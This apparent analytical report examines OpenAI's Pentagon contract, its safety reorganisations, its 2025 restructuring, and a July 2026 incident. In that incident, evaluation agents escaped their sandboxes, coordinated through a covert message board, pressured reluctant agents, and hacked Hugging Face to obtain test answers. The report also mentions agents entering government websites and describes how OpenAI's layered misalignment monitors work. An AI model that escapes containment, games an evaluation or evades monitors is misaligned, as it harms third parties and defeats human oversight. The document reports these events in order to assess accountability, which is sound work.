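OpenAI's account is probably true. The company would struggle to explain Evans's flat denial if the lawsuit later produced a signed copy, and two versions of a contract can easily carry the same number. Other reports also fit OpenAI's account. Albergotti wrote in February that OpenAI was giving the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails, and Marketing Edge, a trade site, reported that Altman told staff the military would not make OpenAI override a model's refusal. But the Pentagon could quickly prove the point by releasing the right document. The Intercept also has an interest in the dispute, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.

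If OpenAI did reject the clause, that would help its case against Kalinowski, because it would show that the company was already bargaining over safeguards weeks before the 27 February deal and that the Pentagon gave way. It would also confirm that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, so the guardrails needed defending. The 27 February contract has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

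### More defence work and a former Army secretary

OpenAI's military business continued to grow after Kalinowski resigned. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI and other companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight companies, while DW lists seven, leaving out Oracle. Kalinowski accepted that AI has a place in national security, so this growth alone does not show that OpenAI ignored her.

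On 2 November OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would take the new post of senior counselor for national security modernization. Driscoll will advise on national and cyber security, mainly with US allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need. According to *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026), the appointment builds on Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, which the company has opened to Ukraine and offered to American utilities.

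Driscoll had left the Pentagon two months earlier, after months of tension with Hegseth. Their reported disagreements concerned promotions and the scale of the Pentagon's modernisation, so his departure is weak evidence of his views on limits to military AI. In office he pushed for cheap battlefield drones and for buying commercial software instead of custom systems. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, described the appointment as part of a longer trend. OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in June 2024 and later that year partnered with Anduril, which makes military drones and defences against them. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that such appointments strengthen the company's business with government agencies but could create conflicts of interest.

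OpenAI described Driscoll's job as helping governments adopt AI responsibly and helping its own teams understand governments. It did not assign him to check whether the Pentagon keeps to the red lines, though he may well help OpenAI notice when a general's request is unwise.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has published parts of its contract, and The Intercept's lawsuit has produced more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's deals with four AI companies. Together, these documents confirm some of what OpenAI has said.

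| OpenAI's claim | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The contract bars intentional domestic surveillance | OpenAI published the wording and Axios saw it | The final signed text, and whether other clauses weaken it |
| The NSA and similar agencies cannot use the service | Statements by OpenAI and Altman | Whether any clause excludes them |
| OpenAI's engineers work alongside the military | The contract of 27 February provides for them | Whether they can see or stop misuse |
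| OpenAI controls its safety filters | OpenAI's own description | Whether it may block a use that is lawful |
| OpenAI can end the contract after a breach | OpenAI's own description | The terms for doing so |

When Axios reported the March additions, the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. Evans said in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The OpenAI amendment that The Intercept describes is dated 27 February, before the March additions, so it doesn't show whether the contract includes them.

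That amendment confirms that OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, where they help government employees install and use the system, which is different from policing how they use it. The government redacted all of the contract's "System Oversight" section, which may contain the protections OpenAI has described. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. This difference doesn't clearly count in OpenAI's favour, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

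Mulligan first promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms, then told an X user that she did not feel obliged to share contract language. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how a military command uses a model could help an enemy. But the meaning of "surveillance" and the conditions for ending the contract are unlikely to reveal any military operation. OpenAI and the Pentagon could publish those parts, or let lawyers with security clearance read the whole contract and report whether it supports OpenAI's claims.

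Even the full contract would show only what the Pentagon is allowed to do with the models. Checking how analysts and commanders use them would require an independent reviewer with access to the logs and the authority to report a breach to someone other than Hegseth.

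## What changed in safety teams and model releases

OpenAI changed how it tests and releases models much more in the second half of 2026 than after any resignation, mainly because its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The best case for a departing employee's influence is a smaller change in May 2024, when OpenAI announced a board committee on safety 11 days after Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products.

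### Where the dissolved teams' work went

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, as Leike and Sutskever left. It told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help reach its safety goals. John Schulman took over scientific leadership of alignment work, but left that August.

The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024. Brundage wrote in his farewell post that its economists would move under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others would spread across the company. Some projects would go to the new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team too in February 2026, calling it a routine reorganisation. The company said the members would do similar work elsewhere but didn't say where.

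Some of Brundage's projects may therefore have been reassigned twice in 16 months, and outsiders can't tell who has them now. Of the three closures, Mission Alignment's probably mattered least for the safety of any particular model, because the team mostly explained the company's purpose to staff and the public.

There is a reasonable argument for spreading safety work across teams, because engineers can ignore a separate safety team and managers can give it too little computing power, as Leike said they did. Someone who works beside the people training a model can catch a problem before anyone has committed to a launch date. But a researcher who joins a product group also gets a manager whose targets may depend on the launch, and outsiders can no longer compare a safety team's budget with what the company promised. The arrangement works only if warnings reach someone who can act on them,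 which did not happen in the summer of 2026.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices. Altman was one of the directors on it, so the person in charge of launching products also helped judge whether they were safe to launch. That September, Altman left and the committee became independent, led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. The attorneys general made the committee's power to halt releases a condition of the 2025 restructuring.

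There is no public case of the committee using that power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee's role after the Hugging Face breach is a little clearer. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and would bring it the finished review. In another version of the same page, OpenAI said the review had the committee's "oversight". These statements show that the directors received information, but not that they overruled anyone. When OpenAI held back a model in September, an executive, head of safety systems Saachi Jain, gave the public explanation. The committee may have pressed for that delay in private, or it may not have needed to.

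### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the models off the internet, and left out some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

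OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on separate tasks found a way to message each other, reached the internet and searched for the answers. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Agents running a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a later legal complaint that Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, which is little data given their access, which included administrator-level control in several parts of its network. The agents were looking for test answers, and a criminal with the same access could have done far more harm.

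OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the breach. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they reasoned. Most already had the right answer but kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra hacking could not have improved their scores.

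Some agents called the activity unethical in their reasoning and took no part. Others raised the same objection but went ahead when another agent told them to. OpenAI's training had evidently taught the models some limits, but not reliably enough to withstand pressure from other agents.

### The warnings that came first

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, about six weeks before it happened, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

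On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team closed some of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know about. Agents had set up a new one by 8 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, after Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent.

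This is the most concrete evidence against OpenAI's way of spreading safety work across teams. One group had seen the warning in May, but the people who needed it in July had not heard about it. OpenAI promised clearer rules only after this failure. They would cover when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, and they could make a dispersed system work. The dissolved teams might not have prevented the breach, since they had worked mostly on other problems.

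OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It had not applied them to these tests because nobody had decided that monitoring them was worth the expense. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, but the monitors it had at the time would probably still have given some warning.

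OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, to study what its agents had done. Their 91-page analysis covered only 7 to 13 July because, according to Fortune, OpenAI had limited it to those dates. That excluded the warnings in May and June and most of the week in which the company failed to notice what had happened. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those periods, which is fairly frank about the mistakes.

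### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI had started to restrict some models before it understood the breach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, reported that the company had paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after limited use by staff revealed failures that its usual tests had missed.

After OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could restart. On 7 August it slowed the release of Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the breach, and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about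 the delay.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced wider measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI said it acted because of the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Leike had asked for a similar shift two years earlier.

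Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore slowed down while its main rival did not, which one would not expect from Brundage's and Adler's arguments about competition. But it was one decision, made weeks after a public embarrassment, so it weakens those arguments only slightly.

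OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. A month may have been enough to build those protections. OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the slowdown added.

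In late September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models, and on Monday 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also driven the agents in the July breach, so OpenAI seems to have applied a lesson from it.

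Robinson's resignation essay cannot have caused this delay. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) dates the essay to 3 October, five days after the announcement of the delay. AP reported that OpenAI researchers had voiced the concerns behind the delay. Robinson worked on the safety team and may have been among those researchers, but no public account identifies Robinson as one of them.

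### Wider monitoring

Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. The rule would have applied to the July tests.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by a human response. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. The checks are staged presumably because examining everything closely would cost too much. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages people on the safety, security and research teams.

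OpenAI said in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company once promised the Superalignment team the same percentage, but of a very different total. The August figure does show that OpenAI will now use a lot of computing power for one kind of safety work, monitoring the models it is building today.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff saw an alert and let the tests continue because they did not think they needed to stop. The new rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue. Brundage had complained in 2025 that OpenAI wanted proof of danger before it would hold a model back. OpenAI did not mention Brundage, however, and the rule does not cover ordinary release decisions.

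*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testing had found several new weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before these changes.

### Pressure from California and Washington

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The suit also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

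The most damaging allegation in the complaint, which Xinhua has summarised, is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. If this is true, people who relied on the company's own reports to judge its record didn't know about roughly two thirds of the incidents. No court has yet ruled on the claim, and the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

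Bonta sued both the corporation and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board has the Safety and Security Committee. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of California's unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted the people misled instead. The suit also seeks binding orders to stop the alleged practices, and these orders could matter more than the money.

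OpenAI also faced pressure from Washington. AP reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump on 29 September, the day after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that technology companies faced new demands to answer for the abuse of their models. The meeting gave OpenAI a reason to look careful, though the company attributed the delay to its researchers' safety concerns.

### Did a resignation cause any of this?

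The table sets each change beside the nearest earlier departure and the main rival cause.

| Change | Date | Nearest earlier departure | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee announced | 28 May 2024 | Leike, 17 May | Board reforms after the 2023 crisis |
| Altman leaves the committee | September 2024 | Schulman, August; praised OpenAI's support for safety | The committee's own 90-day review |
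| Power to halt releases becomes a condition of the restructuring | October 2025 | Cunningham, September; internal complaint about research | Two attorneys general |
| Research restricted | July 2026 | Achiam and Heidecke, early July; no stated objection | The breach |
| Astra slowed, training paused, monitoring widened | August 2026 | The same | The breach; Astra's hacking ability |
| Training paused again | Late September 2026 | Bakalar, reported in August; no stated reason | Agents entering government websites; California's investigation |
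| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | 28 September 2026 | The same | Failed safety tests; White House meeting the next day |
| Layered monitoring described | 29 October 2026 | Robinson, 3 October | Rules adopted in August |

Only the last of these came after Robinson's essay, and the monitoring is based on rules from August. California's lawsuit came too late to explain anything that happened before mid-November. Bonta's investigation is a more plausible influence on the second pause because he announced it in September. However, OpenAI did not mention the investigation and did not receive his subpoena until the 30th.

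Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry had another explanation for the training pauses, an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed. One of them, a popular commentator known as Roon, added that next time the companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". The letter may have made it easier for the companies to pause, but by Roon's account they did so after the accidents had happened.

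Leike has a better claim to some credit for the committee. OpenAI created it soon after his criticism, and Altman had replied to him on X, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do on safety. The committee also lasted and became stronger. But OpenAI did not say it created the committee because of Leike. The company had recently begun training a new frontier model, and its new board had been changing how it supervised the company since the 2023 crisis. Leike's resignation probably made the board act sooner, and perhaps more publicly. It did not get his former team the computing power he had said it lacked.

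The departure of three safety researchers in the week of Robinson's essay is harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 2 October, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, so they did not leave on principle as defined here. Achiam, who had left in July, replied that outsiders could not judge whether so drastic a step was justified without knowing what kind of information was involved.

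Robinson most clearly influenced the 2026 changes through work he did before he resigned. He led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI cited the framework's Critical threshold when it slowed Astra in August, about eight weeks before his essay.

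## Former employees in the fight over OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, 17 former employees asked a federal judge, two state attorneys general, or both to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control of the business. The judge turned them away. The attorneys general were already reviewing the plan, and on 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

### The plan of December 2024

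OpenAI's board published its plan on 27 December 2024 in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would own shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would be rich but have no more say over whether to release a dangerous model than any other minority shareholder.

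OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by late 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and some had negotiated the right to take their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. The board also complained that the existing structure did not let it "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Critics could answer that OpenAI had designed the structure to prevent this.

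Leike and Brundage, who had both resigned that year, objected within a day. Leike wrote that this was "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI". Brundage worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the business too much leeway to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI did not publicly change the plan in response.

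### The brief and the promise to recruits

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, to accept an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The twelve included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Adler and Campbell, and most had worked on AI safety or policy, Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*.

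Former OpenAI employees wrote that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). A donor or a law professor could have made the same argument, but the former employees could also describe how OpenAI had persuaded them to join.

The former employees said OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who worried about AI safety. At a staff meeting in late 2020, Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical", according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). In May 2023 he told the Senate that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Some recruits turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed such assurances,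 according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

This argument is stronger morally than legally. OpenAI also gave these people salaries and equity, and a company can usually change its structure after hiring people who liked the old one. But OpenAI had told recruits that the nonprofit would hold it to its mission when financial incentives conflicted with it, so it cannot easily justify the change by saying it now needs more money.

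The twelve also argued that under shareholders' control OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it. If a careful rival were one year from building AGI and OpenAI were two years away, helping the rival might be best for humanity. But OpenAI's shares would probably lose much of their value, so its shareholders would want it to catch up, even by cutting corners on safety. A nonprofit board could at least decide without any obligation to those shareholders.

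Todor Markov went further in a declaration that accompanied the brief. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that had attracted idealistic staff "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth". This is in tension with the brief, since a nonprofit that provides no real check hardly seems worth saving. The declaration and the brief could both be right if the nonprofit had real powers that its directors had failed to use.

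Markov's job at Anthropic is a reason for caution, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". That is a fair point, but Anthropic had not recruited them with a promise of nonprofit control.

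Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief, writing that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues before her, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She had earlier accepted briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode, an advocacy group. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post explained that facts have to reach a court as evidence, which Musk could have asked the former employees to provide.

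### The letter to the attorneys general

Six days after the brief, in an open letter dated 17 April, Not For Private Gain (2025) urged Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware to stop the restructuring. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed first. The other signatories included nine more former employees, five of whom had signed the brief, as well as law professors, advocacy groups and three Nobel laureates. The group then delivered the letter to OpenAI's board, according to NBC DFW.

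A charity has no shareholders who can sue when it neglects its purpose, so enforcing that purpose falls largely to the state. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

The signatories warned Bonta and Jennings that the plan would reduce the attorneys general's power. While the nonprofit ran the business, they could protect the public from the business by supervising the nonprofit. Once a separate corporation took over, only its shareholders could sue its directors for neglecting the mission, and shareholders have strong reasons to prefer higher returns.

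They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They asked readers to imagine that a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology had controlled the Manhattan Project and sold it in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI had said that it needed a conventional structure to compete for investment and staff. The signatories answered that it had deliberately accepted competitive disadvantages when it chose to be a nonprofit. They also pointed out that although investors had complained about the unfamiliar caps on their profits, OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its capital structure required it to end the nonprofit's control. This was their most practical argument because it suggested a way for OpenAI to satisfy its investors without the change that worried the signatories most, although they wanted to keep the caps too.

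Some of their evidence came from earlier departures. They cited the Superalignment team's missing computing power and the exit agreements that OpenAI abandoned in 2024. A former employee bound by one of those agreements would probably have broken it by signing this letter, so OpenAI may have made the campaign possible when it released former employees from the agreements in May 2024.

### OpenAI's change of plan

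OpenAI changed course 18 days after the letter's date. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI thanked both offices and did not mention its former employees. Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) gave the same reasons and accused Musk of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation".

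In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would drop the caps on investors' profits. The letter's signatories had suggested it could do this without ending the nonprofit's control. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". If that was true, OpenAI could raise money while keeping the nonprofit in control.

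Taylor described the new plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure. In a follow-up letter on 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why it might not be. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit managed the business directly, and the business's operating agreement put the mission above profit. But the directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whoever appoints them. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who favoured profit, but the replacement would have the same duty. Shareholders can sue if directors neglect the mission, but the signatories knew of no reported Delaware case in which any had.

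They asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to state a primary duty to the mission in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. They also wanted the nonprofit to have the power to enforce that duty, or for OpenAI to create equally strong and independent oversight.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings could still block the new plan, and they negotiated for nearly six months. OpenAI accepted 20 requirements before they agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with the original plan.

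| What the April letter asked for | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce this | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 requirements |
| Investors' profits stay capped | Reportedly no | No |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No by default | No |
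| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing and assist | No by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Yes, but the corporation's board judges who is independent |

The first row matters most, but it covers less than the signatories wanted. Directors must ignore profit when deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they may consider it when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law. They could probably also consider profit in decisions about advertising, which Hitzig objected to, unless they treated manipulation of users as a safety question.

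Shareholders can remove directors appointed by the nonprofit with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26 per cent against a removal, roughly nine tenths of the other shares would have to support it. That would be hard to achieve, but it will become easier if new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

The signatories' clearest defeat concerns AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit has no special right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety decisions and directors.

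The nonprofit did much better financially than early reports had suggested. In January 2025 the press estimated its likely stake at about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation. The final stake was 26 per cent, worth $130 billion. At that valuation, 9 to 19 per cent would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger share added at least $35 billion. Jennings had hired the financial adviser Moelis to help analyse the deal, and her office deserves more credit for this gain than the former employees, who had argued that money was not the main issue. The nonprofit also gave up all profits above the old caps, and OpenAI has not published enough information for outsiders to value them.

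The attorneys general may now supervise OpenAI more closely, though their oversight covers a smaller part of the business. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least once a quarter. The officials can also hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine any deal that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. The campaigners called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission.

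### Musk's trial

Musk continued his lawsuit after OpenAI changed its plan, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He said he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He accused the company, Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donations for the purpose donors intended. He also accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted the court to hold OpenAI to its original commitments and remove Altman as a director.

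Under questioning, Musk acknowledged that no contract set terms for his donations. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). Like the former employees' brief, his argument relied on what OpenAI had said it was. Sutskever and Toner also testified, but their evidence about Altman's honesty did not settle what OpenAI owed donors or recruits.

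On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said there was so much evidence for it that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). There is no public sign of a ruling on appeal.

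The verdict was a complete win for OpenAI, but it did not settle whether the company had betrayed its mission, because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. That finding meant they did not need to consider Microsoft's role. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

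The attorneys general were a much better audience for the former employees than the court was. The deadline that defeated Musk did not hinder them, because they were reviewing a deal that OpenAI had not yet completed. They were also acting on behalf of the public and did not need to prove that anyone had wronged them years earlier.

### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

OpenAI changed its plan after the brief and the letter, but it had come under other pressure earlier. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before either document. Her office says it focused from the start on keeping the nonprofit in control, putting the safety mission first and getting the nonprofit a fair deal. In February 2025, as Not For Private Gain noted, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The company may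 therefore have been moving towards some form of nonprofit control before the brief and the letter.

The attorneys general have the best documented claim to credit for the change, because both OpenAI and Jennings cited OpenAI's talks with them as a reason for it. Both had an interest in saying so, since Jennings had an achievement to announce and OpenAI still needed the attorneys general's approval in May 2025. But the attorneys general did have the power to block the deal, which the former employees could only ask them to use.

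Musk's influence is harder to judge. Altman reportedly told journalists that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision, but Fortune (2025) was skeptical. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and had good reason to deny him credit. The suit also threatened OpenAI's funding, because investors' money depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025 and the trial was not due until the following spring. Musk probably added to the pressure for a safer compromise, even though he later lost the case.

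Civil society groups have a somewhat better documented claim than former employees to have influenced the restructuring, since OpenAI credited "civic leaders". That phrase is vague, though, and could refer to the commission of civic leaders that OpenAI had set up to advise it. The campaigners thanked former employees, the attorneys general and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of public advocates, without ranking them.

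Former employees may have mattered most by making the case against the plan more credible. Musk owned a competing AI company, as did Meta, which had also urged Bonta to block the plan, according to The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital*. Officials could easily suspect both of wanting to hurt a rival, but it was harder to suspect someone like Markov, whose savings were at stake, of opposing the plan for money.

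The condition about the Charter is the most likely to reflect the former employees' influence. The twelve had built much of their brief around the Charter, and the April letter asked whether the new corporation would recommit to it. Jennings's office did not list keeping the Charter among the three priorities for its review, yet one of its attorneys later called it "one of the key concessions that we got". No public document connects the condition to the former employees, and any competent lawyer who studied OpenAI would have found the Charter. Still, former employees probably helped to persuade the officials that keeping it was worth demanding.

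The nonprofit has kept formal control since October 2025. The Charter is in a weaker position, partly because Altman's 2026 principles omit its promise to stop and assist. OpenAI accepted the Charter as a condition of the deal, but it also left that promise out of the corporation's certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the corporation legally.

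## Whether leaving does more than staying

The former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring could campaign freely because they had left, but they had also given up any say inside the company. In the autumn of 2026, current and recently departed employees of AI companies argued publicly about whether that freedom is worth the lost influence.

### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI models possible, thinks it is. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter published on 8 October, he addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He did not condemn people who stay, and he accepted that they have far more information and resources than the public. The case for leaving needs three claims:

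1. People who stay lend the company their skill and their good name.
2. They cannot change its priorities from inside.
3. They can do more outside, by speaking freely, pressing for laws or building something safer.

Someone who trains more capable models clearly contributes to the AI race, but a safety researcher can also do so unintentionally. When a model fails a safety test, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in September, the researcher who fixes the fault also brings the launch closer. That is good if the fix is real, but bad if it only gets the model past the test.

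Events at OpenAI are good evidence that insiders struggle to change a company's priorities. Leike led a team and had a public promise of computing power, and he still could not change the company's priorities. Meyer adds that staff reportedly got just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before its launch. Bengio argued that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He also quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, on colleagues who "have accepted that the whole race is happening" and so concentrate on their work.

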